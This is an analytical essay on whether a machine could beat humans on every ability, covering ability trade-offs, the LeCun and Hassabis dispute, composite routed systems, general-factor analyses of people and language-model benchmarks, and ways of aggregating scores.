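A model with a single parameter *w* can face a trade-off between two tasks. Suppose its error is (*w* − 1)² on the first task and (*w* + 1)² on the second. Training on the first task alone would give *w* = 1 and training on the second alone would give *w* = −1, each with no error on its own task. Training on both together leads to *w* = 0, where the two adjustments cancel and the error is 1 on each task. A second parameter would remove this conflict, because a model with a separate parameter for each task would have no error on either.

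Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks helps when the tasks share an underlying structure. They count models that send each query to a specialized subset of their parameters as evidence for their view, since such models become broad by containing many specialized parts.

Their best-known example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which made dramatic progress by concentrating on that one problem. They expect that an AI that also had to fold laundry would not match a specialist at predicting protein shapes "unless it internally recovers specialization", for example by having a dedicated part for each job. They do not compare AlphaFold with a general model that was also trained on proteins, so the example shows that concentrating on one task can work very well, but not how much worse a broader model would do.

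The exception removes much of the support Kelly's argument would need. A single machine could have one part for proteins and another for laundry, and still beat people at both. Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, the goal proposed in place of AGI, is a system that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do. It doesn't need to have mastered all those tasks at once. But if it can learn each one without having to forget the others, it will eventually beat people at all of them.

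### General and universal intelligence

The paper grew out of a public argument. In December 2025 LeCun, who was about to leave Meta, said on the podcast The Information Bottleneck that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that people only seem general to themselves. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence.

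Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree in the problems it learns from. He called the brain general in the sense that its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He compared brains and large AI models to Turing machines, idealized computers with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation. He found it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all, along with science and the 747.

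Elon Musk's contribution was shorter. He wrote "Demis is right", according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun*.

Goldfeder and colleagues deny confusing the two ideas, arguing that humans have neither kind of intelligence. Universal intelligence means acting well in every computable environment, which people can't do. Even if brains are roughly equivalent to Turing machines, which Goldfeder and colleagues don't consider obvious, people have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

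They have the stronger argument on this point. An old laptop is also roughly a Turing machine, so knowing that a mind is one is almost no help in judging how well it performs in the time it has. Hassabis's example of the invention of chess is more convincing, since evolution can't have prepared anyone specifically for board games or aircraft design. People can evidently use evolved abilities for purposes far from their original ones, even if those purposes are a small part of everything possible.

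Much of the dispute between Hassabis and LeCun is over what counts as "general". Both agree that people are limited and that finite systems have to specialize. Neither position rules out a machine that is better than humans at everything. If Hassabis is right, AI models have the same kind of generality as brains. If LeCun is right, humans are good at only a narrow range of tasks, so a machine would have fewer human strengths to surpass.

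The two men agreed more about the abilities of actual machines, at least for a while. Fortune (2026) reported from Davos in January that both thought the language models of the time were not a path to human-level intelligence. Hassabis has since brought his forecast forward. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), an article on his interview with the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that in October he expected AGI within two to three years. He requires AGI to cover the full range of human cognition and to think originally.

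### Specialists, generalists and unequal budgets

LeCun says people are bad at chess because they can't explore possible moves fast enough and don't have enough memory to keep track of them. This suggests that a generalist with much more speed and memory than a person would play better than people do.

Suppose a person divides *H* units of some resource equally among *k* tasks, and a machine divides *M* units equally among *n* tasks, which include all of the person's. Let *e* be the number of units the machine needs to match what the person does with one unit. The machine beats the person on every human task if

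*M*/*n* > *e* × *H*/*k*.

Suppose the person has 100 units for 100 tasks, and an equally efficient machine has 2,000 units for 1,000 tasks. The person puts one unit into each task and the machine puts in two, so the machine wins all 100. A specialist that put all 2,000 units into one task would beat both of them at it, but the first machine would still beat the person at all 100 tasks, as in the earlier example with a budget of 160.

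Their argument about shares that approach zero applies to machines that must learn infinitely many tasks. A machine needs to learn only a finite list of tasks to beat humans at everything they do. That list need not include the two matching pixels on Hoel's television screen.

The person may be much more efficient at some tasks. If the machine needs 50 units to match one human unit at walking over rough ground, it can put 51 units there and a little over one unit into each of the other 999 tasks. This takes about 1,050 units, well within its budget of 2,000. But if it needed a million units for walking, it would have to give up on beating people at walking or find a better design. LeCun's remark that robots still can't do what any cat can do suggests that such cases may be found among physical skills. A large gap there would be a problem with one ability, and it would last as budgets grow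 only if people were nearly unbeatable at that ability.

The formula treats the tasks as separate. As in the earlier table of efforts, a broad machine needs fewer resources than the formula gives if its tasks share some requirements, and more if the tasks conflict. Which effect is larger depends on the tasks and on how engineers train the machine.

### What training on one task does to the others

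Mathematics is a good place to look for trade-offs because developers have trained many language models intensively on it. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 openly available models that had extra training in reasoning. The tests covered mathematics, science questions, programming, planning and following instructions. Most models that did well at mathematics did not carry their gains over to other fields.

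Those models differed in many ways, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment. They trained copies of one 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone, using two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it tries problems, and training makes the approaches that led to correct answers more likely. Both methods improved the model's mathematics, but the copies trained by imitation often lost general abilities, while those trained by reinforcement learning tended to improve in other fields.

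The choice of method thus determined whether learning mathematics helped or harmed other skills. If learning mathematics had required giving up those skills, both methods should have harmed them. The models that forgot were therefore inside the frontier. The experiment used one family of models and a few fields, so it doesn't rule out smaller losses in untested skills.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) offer an explanation in *RL's Razor*. They compared the same two methods on language models and on models that control robots. When the methods reached similar performance on a new task, reinforcement learning preserved old abilities much better. Models forgot more the further training had shifted their behavior on the new task. There are usually many ways to do a task well, and a model that practices on its own attempts tends to settle on one close to what it already does. A model that copies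 someone else's solutions may have to change much more.

Forgetting is also easier to work around in a model than in a person. Designers can keep a copy of the model from before the new training, mix some of the old material into the new training data, or put the new skill into a separate set of parameters and leave the originals unchanged. These methods take extra storage or computing time, but they let designers avoid trading one ability for another.

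Adding a language to a model takes up capacity that other languages could use, but related languages can also help each other. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in *ATLAS*, a study of 774 training runs. They trained models with 10 million to 8 billion parameters on more than 400 languages and tested them on 48. They also estimated, for 1,444 pairings of 38 languages, how much training in one language helps or hinders another.

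They found that a developer who wants to double the number of languages without the model getting worse at any of them should make it 1.18 times as large and use 1.66 times as much text in total. Since the text now covers twice as many languages, each gets 83% as much as before. The model has to be larger because the languages compete for its capacity, but each language needs less text because training on the others helps.

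The computing needed for training is roughly proportional to the model's size times the amount of text, so it rises by a factor of 1.18 × 1.66, or about 1.96. Training two separate models, each for half of the languages, would take twice as much computing as training one of them. The combined model therefore takes about as much computing to train as the pair, and it is much smaller than the two together. This is close to the case in which the efforts for different abilities add up, and far from the one in which each added ability makes all the work 10% harder.

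The study measured how well models predict text, and its largest models were small compared with the leading commercial ones. Languages also have much more in common than proteins and laundry do, so combining those two might save nothing. But designers can also more easily keep tasks apart when they have too little in common to help each other.

### General and specialized systems in contests

Competitions give some direct comparisons. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a special version of the o1 model prepared for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. Engineers gave it extra training in programming and hand-designed a procedure for generating, sorting and choosing its answers. Under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem, it scored 213 points and placed in the 49th percentile. With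 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, enough for a gold medal.

OpenAI then gave the same problems to o3, a later general model, without the hand-designed procedure. It scored about 396 with only 50 submissions.

Something similar happened in mathematics. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, two specialized Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together earned 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems spent up to three days on some of them. A year later a version of Google's general model Gemini earned 35 points, a gold-medal score, working in ordinary language within the contest's time limit of 4.5 hours a day.

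In both comparisons, the general model was newer than the specialist it outscored and benefited from more training. The problems at the mathematical olympiad also change every year, and Google had given Gemini a collection of good solutions and some general hints about olympiad problems. A new specialist might win again if designers spent as much on it, as Goldfeder and colleagues would predict. But human brains don't get bigger each year, so comparing old specialists with newer, better-funded generalists is closer to the comparison that matters for Kelly's prediction.

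Specialized programs can have a very large advantage over general ones, as they do in chess. A chess program examines enormous numbers of positions with code written only for that purpose, and it plays much better than a language model that chooses moves by predicting text. But a general model can run the chess program instead of choosing moves itself.

### Several specialists behind one router

A composite system consists of several specialized parts and a router, a component that sends each task to a suitable part. If the router always chooses the best part, then on each metric

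score of the system = the highest score of any of its parts.

Such a system beats a person on every metric if, for each metric, it has a part that beats the person. No part needs to be good at more than one thing, so the system could beat the person on every metric even if all of Kelly's trade-offs held within each part.

Kelly could reply that this is several machines in one box. His physical analogy makes that reply seem natural, since a crane and a racing car parked in the same garage are still two machines. Bolting the crane to the car would slow the car down, but a chess program that sits unused in storage doesn't slow down a translation program, so designers can add it without making the translation program worse.

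Counting machines is also harder when the parts are inside one model. Models that route each query to a subset of their parameters look like a single program to their users, and engineers train the router and the parts together. Goldfeder and colleagues describe the brain itself as "a system of systems", and Tooby thought of minds as bundles of specialized programs. If a brain like that counts as one mind, it would be arbitrary to disqualify a machine just because it has parts. One could still require the parts to share information and work toward the same goal, as the parts of a person usually do. This would exclude a folder of unrelated programs, but not necessarily a well-integrated composite.

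Real routers make mistakes. Take the specialist from the first example, machine A at (90, 10), and a second one at (10, 90). If the router picks the right part with probability *p*, the system's average score on either metric is

90*p* + 10(1 − *p*).

The system beats a person at (50, 50) if its router is right more than half the time, but the router must be right more than 87.5% of the time for the system to beat a person at (80, 80). So accurate routing matters most when the parts are only slightly better than people. Routing may also be harder in daily life than on a test, because a request for help with a letter isn't labeled as a legal problem.

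A very broad system could be expensive to build and still cheap to run. A system with 1,000 equally large parts needs 1,000 times the storage of one part, and someone has to build them all. But if it uses one part at a time, answering a question takes only about as much computing as that part needs, plus whatever the router uses to choose it.

Some tasks require several abilities at once, and sending them to the best single part may not work. A doctor who has to explain a frightening diagnosis needs to understand the disease and notice how the patient is taking the news. An expert in either alone would do it badly. Suppose that the score on a task of this kind is recall times planning, divided by 100:

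| | Recall | Planning | Task that needs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| Recall specialist | 90 | 10 | 9 |
| Planning specialist | 10 | 90 | 9 |
| Composite that picks one part for each task | 90 | 90 | 9 |
| Composite whose parts cooperate perfectly | 90 | 90 | 81 |

The composite that only picks a part beats the person on both separate abilities but loses badly on the combined task. It therefore doesn't beat the person on every metric if the combined task counts as one, and Kelly's "all we do" surely includes such tasks. Ten abilities have 1,013 combinations of two or more, so the composite could fail on many combined tasks.

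A composite does better if its parts can pass work back and forth. The one in the last row could lose more than two-thirds of its 81 points to poor coordination and still beat the person's 25. Long tasks are harder because they need more handovers between parts. If each handover succeeds 95% of the time and one failure ruins the task, the composite's average score falls below 25 once the task needs 23 handovers.

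According to *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, Kelly and Hoel both think that joining different kinds of thinking into a working whole takes more resources than any other part of intelligence. They may be right, and a machine made of separate parts would use those resources in handovers between the parts. People also have to manage handovers when a task is too big for one person. A surgeon and an anesthetist have to coordinate through speech, which the post calls "deeply vague", while the parts of a machine can exchange complete records of what they have done. Engineers can also train the parts on combined tasks until they cooperate better. Or they can train one model to do the whole task, though that again raises the question of how much its abilities interfere with each other.

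## Whether abilities rise together in people and in AI models

Experiments on single models can show two tasks interfering with each other, but each experiment covers only a few abilities. Psychologists and AI researchers also have broader data from testing many people or models on many abilities. People and models that do well on one test usually do well on the others. This is the main evidence for the view most opposed to Kelly's, that abilities rise together, so a machine that improves at one thing tends to improve at the rest.

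### The general factor in people

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who scored well on one mental test tended to score well on others, even when the tests seemed to have little in common. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. Spearman proposed that a single hidden quantity, general intelligence or *g*, caused it.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, summarizes the evidence since then. The pattern holds across many sets of tests and many populations, and one statistical factor typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance in people's scores. When researchers extracted *g* from separately constructed sets of tests, the results correlated at more than 0.95, so *g* depends little on which tests they use.

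A common way to find such a factor is principal component analysis:

1. Put all the tests on one scale by subtracting each test's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Every test then has a variance of 1.
2. Give each test a weight and add up each person's weighted scores. Choose the weights that make these totals vary as much as possible from person to person. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise bigger weights would always win.
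3. The resulting total is the first component. Its variance divided by the number of tests is the share of variance it explains.
4. Subtract what the first component predicts from every score, then repeat the procedure on the remainders to get the second component, and so on.

With two tests that correlate at 0.8, the best weights are equal and the first component has a variance of 1.8 out of a total of 2, or 90%. With two unrelated tests it still has 50%, so a share is only impressive if it is well above what unrelated tests would give. If *K* tests all correlate with each other at *r*, then

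share of the first component = (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) / *K*.

For ten tests, a share of 40 to 60% corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.33 to 0.56. Correlations that size are substantial, but they still allow many people to be good at one thing and bad at another.

### Three explanations of the positive manifold

Spearman thought the tests correlate because they share a cause, which he described as a kind of mental energy. Later candidates include the speed of mental processing and a particular network in the brain. If a cause like this were the whole explanation, improving it would raise every ability at once.

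Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the correlations could arise without a common cause. Suppose the mind contains many small independent processes, and each test draws on a random selection of them. Two tests will then usually have some processes in common. If the first uses a fraction *p* of *N* processes and the second a fraction *q*, they share about *pqN*. When each process contributes equally, the scores have variances of *pN* and *qN* and a covariance of *pqN*, so

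correlation = *pqN* / √(*pN* × *qN*) = √(*pq*).

If every test uses half of the processes, all the correlations between tests are about 0.5, and the first component of ten tests explains 55% of the variance. That share is well within the range for people, even though nothing in this imaginary mind corresponds to general intelligence. Improving one process would help only the tests that use it.

Han van der Maas and his co-authors proposed a third explanation in 2006, called mutualism, in which abilities help each other grow. A child who reads well learns more history, and knowing some history makes the next book easier to read. In a simple version, two abilities would reach levels *a* and *b* on their own, and each gets a boost equal to a fraction *m* of the other's final level:

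*x* = *a* + *my*, *y* = *b* + *mx*.

Solving these equations gives *x* = (*a* + *mb*)/(1 − *m*²) and *y* = (*b* + *ma*)/(1 − *m*²). If *m* is 0.25, a person who would have reached (30, 30) without the boosts reaches (40, 40), and one who would have reached (40, 20) reaches (48, 32). Even if *a* and *b* are uncorrelated across people and have equal variance, the final abilities have a correlation of 2*m*/(1 + *m*²), or 0.47.

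These explanations can all be partly true, and we can't tell from the correlations alone which matters most. In all three, improving one ability either helps the others or doesn't affect them. But the positive manifold is also compatible with trade-offs. People with more resources can be better at everything even if abilities compete within each person, as in the model of acquisition and allocation.

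Krakauer cites evidence of a general factor in mice too, and notes that researchers are having the same argument over correlation and causation about many other species.

### The general factor in AI models

Researchers look for a general factor in AI by treating models as the test-takers and benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, as the tests. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac did this in 2024 with 591 language models and 12 benchmarks, and found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variance in scores. They called it achievement rather than intelligence because it resembled acquired knowledge and they found little evidence that the models could solve unfamiliar problems.

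More recent studies also find a large general factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analyzed scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis for 156 models on ten benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark's loading on that factor (roughly, its correlation with the factor) was above 0.76.

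Krakauer collected published scores for 39 models released from February 2019 to December 2025. Only 19 of them had scores on all five of his core benchmarks:

- MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many school and professional subjects
- GSM8K, grade-school math word problems
- MATH, competition mathematics
- HumanEval, short programming tasks
- GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions

For these 19 models, the first component explained 90% of the variance, with nearly equal weights on the five benchmarks. An average correlation of about 0.88 between benchmarks would produce a share that high.

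He also divided the models by release date and analyzed each period separately, leaving out GPQA Diamond:

| Period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024, when reasoning models arrived | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer interprets this as the rise and fall of a general factor. At first, all the leading developers built larger networks and trained them on more data. Then they began to specialize, building models that reason at length before answering, use tools, or have extra training in programming.

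The last row is very weak evidence, as Krakauer acknowledges. When he shuffled the scores of the seven models in the third period to remove any real relationship, the first component still explained at least 64% of the variance about one time in twenty. Such flukes are more common with only four models. Four models can also differ in at most three independent ways, so the variance in all four benchmarks has to fit into three components, and we should expect a sizable second component even from noise.

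The earlier decline is based on more data. With all five benchmarks, the share fell from 92% among the seven models in the second period to 77% among the seven in the third. Krakauer argues that progress over time can't explain this, because there is almost no trend within six months. But the second period lasted 13 months. MATH scores in his data rose by about 34 points a year, so ordinary progress could separate the first and last models by 37 points in the second period and only 17 in the third. The longer period would show a stronger general factor even if developers had not started to specialize.

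### Why newer models do better on everything

The same problem affects nearly every study of this kind. A model from 2025 was usually trained with far more computing power and data than one from 2020, and it scores higher on almost any test. Mixing old and new models therefore produces high correlations between test scores, regardless of how abilities are related within a model.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. Rank correlation measures only how closely two benchmarks agree on the order of the models. The figure was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding benchmarks, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. But one of the benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models so far apart in ability will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark.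 Epoch AI adds that some benchmarks correlate highly for this reason even though current models differ on them.

Krakauer removes the effect of time by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date, then analyzing how far each model is above or below the line. The first component now explains 77% of the variance instead of 90%. All ten correlations between benchmarks remain positive, with an average of 0.71. So a model that is better than expected for its release date at competition mathematics also tends to be better than expected at programming.

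Correlations this strong would make it easier for a machine to beat humans on every metric. In the earlier model of a machine with random scores, the machine needed an average lead of 1.50 standard deviations to have an even chance of beating a person on all ten metrics if the metrics were independent. With a correlation of 0.71 between every pair, it would need a lead of about 0.83. However, five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming may be much more closely related to one another than ten metrics chosen from everything people do.

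Removing the trend also doesn't remove differences between developers. Two models released on the same day may have had very different budgets, and the one with the larger budget may be better at everything because its developer could afford to improve everything.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) compares the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 kinds of problems, including logical deduction, detecting sarcasm and identifying shapes from drawing code. The average rank correlation between two kinds of problems was 0.64. After controlling for the number of parameters, one measure of scale, it was 0.48, and the correlations for a few pairs became slightly negative. This adjustment doesn't account for differences in training, since developers can train a model of a given size for longer or on better data. Many of the models are also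 closely related, as the leaderboard they came from had 4,576 models but only 64 distinct architectures. It therefore contains much less independent evidence than the number of models suggests.

Kearns also shows how much the size of the general factor depends on the method. In an ordinary factor analysis of his data, one factor explained 72% of the variance that the tests share. He suspected that this factor mostly reflected model size. When he controlled for size and also allowed for the S-shaped way in which scores rise from guessing to perfect, the two largest factors explained 41% and 36%. Allowing for the S-shape alone gave 41% and 37%, so the single dominant factor disappeared because of that change rather than the control for size. His method also lets factors correlate, so finding several factors doesn't mean that the underlying abilities are unrelated.

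Developers also train models on overlapping collections of text from the internet, so a model that learned more from this text may do better on many benchmarks at once. If the text includes benchmark questions and answers, memorizing them can raise several of a model's scores. And developers know which benchmarks people will use to judge their products. A company that works hard on ten of these will tend to improve on all ten, even if the work on each doesn't help with the others.

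### Whether models specialize beneath the general factor

Some of Krakauer's results seem to suggest trade-offs instead. He subtracted the scores predicted by the first component from each model's five actual scores, then calculated the correlations between the remainders, or residuals. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. He concludes that, apart from the general factor, gains in one capability come at the expense of another, with knowledge trading off against programming, for example.

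But subtracting the first component makes the average negative whether or not abilities compete. Let *z*₁ to *z*_*K* be a model's standardized scores on *K* tests. If all the tests have equal weights, each weight is 1/√*K*, and the first component predicts the same score on every test, namely the model's own average *z̄*. The residual on test *j* is therefore

*e*_*j* = *z*_*j* − *z̄*.

The residuals of each model always add up to zero, so their sum has no variance. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. If *v* is the average variance of the residuals and *c* the average covariance between two of them, then

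*Kv* + *K*(*K* − 1)*c* = 0, so *c* = −*v*/(*K* − 1).

If the residuals vary about equally, their average correlation is

−1/(*K* − 1).

For five tests this is −0.25. Krakauer's weights range from 0.44 to 0.46, and equal weights would each be 0.447, so his average of −0.24 is almost exactly the value expected from the arithmetic alone and is not evidence of trade-offs.

Suppose, for example, that a model's standardized scores are 2, 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0. Its average is 1, so its residuals are 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1. Its developers then raise the first score to 3 and leave the others unchanged. The average rises to 1.2, so the first residual rises to 1.8 and the other four each fall by 0.2, even though the model hasn't become worse at anything.

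The differences between pairs could still be informative, because several residual correlations are far from −0.25. The correlation is +0.59 between MATH and GPQA Diamond and +0.53 between GSM8K and HumanEval, so Krakauer groups the first pair into a reasoning cluster and the second into an execution cluster. Correlations between the clusters are strongly negative, such as −0.80 between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond.

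But clusters alone can produce such numbers. Imagine models in which no ability ever competes with another. Each score is the sum of a general part and a specific part, and the general part has 5.8 times the variance. The specific parts of MATH and GPQA Diamond have a correlation of 0.75, as do those of GSM8K and HumanEval, and all the other specific parts are unrelated. The first component then explains 90% of the variance, as it does in Krakauer's data, and the residual correlations are similar too:

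| Pairs of benchmarks | Krakauer's models | Imaginary models without trade-offs |
|---|---|---|
| In the same cluster (2 pairs) | +0.56 on average | +0.60 |
| In different clusters (4 pairs) | −0.66 on average | −0.62 |
| MMLU and another benchmark (4 pairs) | −0.22 on average | −0.30 |
| All ten pairs | −0.24 on average | −0.25 |

A real trade-off between reasoning and execution could produce the same pattern, so we can't tell from the residuals whether the skills compete or merely form two groups. The supposed conflict between knowledge and programming has even less support, because the correlation of −0.40 between MMLU and HumanEval is not far from the −0.25 that the arithmetic alone produces.

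With four benchmarks, the expected average residual correlation is −0.33, so most of the six pairs should be negative in any period. Four pairs were negative in both the second and third periods, which Krakauer also takes to show that the trade-offs are real. The reasoning cluster was much less stable. The correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond fell from +0.92 to +0.13, though with seven models in each period that may be partly chance.

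Scores with the time trend removed are a better place to look for conflict, because they still include the general factor. The weakest correlation among them is +0.47, between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond, the pair that looked most opposed in the residuals. Models that scored above the trend for their date on grade-school math usually did so on graduate-level science too.

Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, found a negative relationship that the arithmetic doesn't force. He used factor analysis, which treats the general factor as a hidden variable and gives each benchmark its own error, and these errors don't have to cancel out. Across 3,792 models and six benchmarks, a single factor had high loadings but fit the data poorly. A standard measure of misfit was 0.30, and researchers usually want 0.10 or less. The fit improved when he let some of the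 errors correlate. The errors for HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and TruthfulQA, which asks questions that many people get wrong because of popular misconceptions, correlated at −0.56. The errors for MMLU and GSM8K correlated at +0.40, probably because MMLU also includes mathematics.

Federiakin suggests that common sense may conflict with factual accuracy. This is plausible, since a model that has learned what people usually say will also have learned their mistakes. But his estimates imply an overall correlation of about +0.46 between HellaSwag and TruthfulQA scores, so even if there is a conflict, models that do better on one still tend to do better on the other.

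### Claudiness

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for a second component in a broader set of benchmarks, all created since 2023. The first component explains about half of the variance, and the benchmarks that contribute most to it have positive weights. The second is only borderline significant. Its weights are high and positive for tests of long tasks, such as office work or operating a computer, and negative for some vision tests and the hardest mathematics problems.

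A colleague of the post's author immediately recognized the pattern as Claude's. The five models that score highest on this component are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that score lowest are all from OpenAI, including GPT-5.

Some negative weights would appear even without a trade-off, because components must be at right angles to each other. This means that if you multiply two components' weights benchmark by benchmark, the products must add up to zero. When the first component's weights are all positive, the second must therefore have some of each sign. But the particular benchmarks with negative weights match what people generally believe about Anthropic's priorities. The post describes the pattern as deliberate.

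If so, it reflects how a company chose to divide its effort. A company with a fixed budget that spends more on long tasks has less to spend on mathematics, but it might improve both the next year with a larger budget. The component would show a limit on the technology only if Anthropic had tried just as hard at mathematics and found that success there made Claude worse at long tasks.

The post then describes two worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so developers can only raise that ability, which improves everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and developers fund all of it because customers want models that can do many things. The author considers the Claude pattern slight evidence for the contingent world, because heavy investment in programming and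 long tasks didn't make the models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

The deep world resembles Spearman's explanation of *g*. The contingent world has no such simple counterpart in people, because no company decides which abilities a child will have. A machine could beat humans on every metric in either world. In the deep world, developers would get many of the abilities without working on each one separately. In the contingent world they would have to invest in each one, as in the earlier case in which efforts add up, and progress on rarely tested abilities could stop if that investment ended.

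The post suggests testing whether scores on an unusual benchmark, one that developers have not prepared for, correlate with general capability. Haznitrama and colleagues ran a similar test. They adapted three tests that psychologists use on people: Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker finds the missing piece of a pattern; a search for hidden tokens, which tests spatial working memory; and a card-sorting game whose rule changes without warning. Across ten models, the average score on these tests had a correlation of 0.86 with the average score on 11 standard benchmarks. This favors the deep world, unless the tests or similar puzzles were in the training data.

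But the image version of Raven's had a correlation of only 0.09 with the standard benchmarks. This is surprising because Raven's is a classic test of reasoning in people, but with so few models, a true correlation of 0.6 could easily have gone unnoticed. The result may also reflect how well models interpret images more than how well they reason.

### Models that don't dominate each other

Even strongly correlated abilities leave room for different profiles. In one part of the study, Haznitrama and colleagues gave models 200 pattern puzzles made of text symbols, once with eight possible answers to choose from and once with no options. They also gave puzzles of each kind to nine people:

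| | Multiple choice | Free answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 69.0% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5 | 54.0% | 60.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.0% | 38.5% |
| People, on average | 43.0% | 44.4% |

On these two metrics, Grok 4 Fast dominates Claude Sonnet 4 and the average person. GPT-5 also dominates the average person, but neither it nor Grok 4 Fast dominates the other. Claude Sonnet 4 beats the average person on multiple choice but loses on free answers. All three models are from 2025. The researchers turned off extended reasoning for Grok and Claude because it used up the space for their answers, and GPT-5's 5-point lead over Grok on free answers is small enough that it could be chance. Still, changing only the answer format reversed the order of GPT-5 and Grok, so we should expect many reversals across a long list of abilities.

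The profiles of models and people differ even more. When the tests used text, the best models matched or exceeded the human range on all three psychological tests, but most models did worse when the same kinds of tasks used images. In the harder image version of the token search, Gemini 3 Pro averaged 0.79 out of 1, and its results varied widely between runs. People averaged 0.88 from memory, and higher when they, like the models, could see a record of past moves.

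People and models also found different versions of the tests hard. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro matched the human pattern of difficulty about as well as people matched each other. For the other eight models, the correlation with that pattern was near zero or negative. A general factor among models is therefore a poor guide to how models compare with people. It means that a better model will probably beat other models at most things, but people may still be well ahead at some of them.

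### An experiment that could reveal trade-offs

To test whether two abilities trade off, researchers could train many copies of a model, each with the same design and total amount of computing, and vary only the mix of training material. Some copies might get 20% programming and 80% biology, others equal amounts, and others 80% programming and 20% biology. Training several copies on each mix would average out chance differences. The researchers would then repeat the experiment with more computing per copy.

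If more programming always went with worse biology, the abilities would trade off at that budget. If some mixture beat all the others on both tests, the two kinds of material would be helping each other at least up to that point. Suppose the results looked like this, with a person at (50, 50):

| Budget | Mostly biology | Equal amounts | Mostly programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | (30, 50) | (42, 42) | (50, 30) |
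| Large | (55, 75) | (68, 68) | (75, 55) |

The first score in each pair is for programming and the second for biology. Among models with the same budget, there is a clear trade-off between the scores, with a correlation below −0.9. But someone who pooled all six models without knowing their budgets would find a positive correlation of about 0.4 and might conclude that the abilities rise together. All of the large models beat the person on both metrics, and none of the small ones do.

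The earlier experiments on mathematics training and on adding languages were partial versions of this. A full version would need tests from many unrelated fields, including some that no developer targets, and models large enough for the results to apply to leading systems. Researchers would also have to tune the training separately for each mixture. Otherwise a model might score badly because of a poor training method, and they would wrongly conclude that its mixture was on the frontier when it could still be improved.

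## Measuring and forecasting general capability

A full version of that experiment would give each model dozens of scores, but people who compare AI systems usually want one. How well one number can summarize dozens depends on how the abilities are related. Suppose someone guesses a machine's score on one of ten metrics. Without any other information, the guess would typically be off by one standard deviation. If every pair of metrics has a correlation of 0.8, knowing the machine's average across all ten cuts the typical error to 0.42 standard deviations. If the metrics are independent, knowing the average cuts the error only to 0.95. If they trade off so strongly that every machine has the same average, knowing it doesn't help at all.

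### Averages and weak points

Suppose a person scores 50 on each of four metrics, and two new machines, A and B, score (90, 90, 90, 20) and (60, 60, 60, 60). Common ways to combine the scores include the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means. The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average. For four scores, the geometric mean is the fourth root of their product, and the harmonic mean is 4 divided by the sum of their reciprocals.

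| | Person | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 50 | 72.5 | 60 |
| Geometric mean | 50 | 61.8 | 60 |
| Harmonic mean | 50 | 48 | 60 |
| Lowest score | 50 | 20 | 60 |
| Smallest lead over the person | – | −30 | +10 |

A has the higher arithmetic and geometric means, but only B dominates the person. The harmonic mean penalizes low scores more heavily and puts A below the person, but it isn't a reliable test of dominance. Nine scores of 90 and one of 40 have a harmonic mean of 80, yet a person who scores 50 on every metric does better on the one with the score of 40.

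The machine's lowest score gives the right answer here only because the person's scores are all equal. Against a person at (80, 50, 50, 20), B would lose on the first metric even though its lowest score is 60. The last row shows the general test, which is whether the smallest difference is positive when the person's score is subtracted from the machine's on each metric.

An average can also hide how hard the failed tasks were. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, point out that of two systems with the same mean, one may fail only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. They propose to measure generality by how tightly a system's successes cluster on a scale of difficulty. If *ψ*(*h*) is the success rate at difficulty *h*, and *h̄* is the average difficulty of the successes, then

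generality = 1/*S*, where *S*² = ∫ (*h* − *h̄*)² *ψ*(*h*) d*h*.

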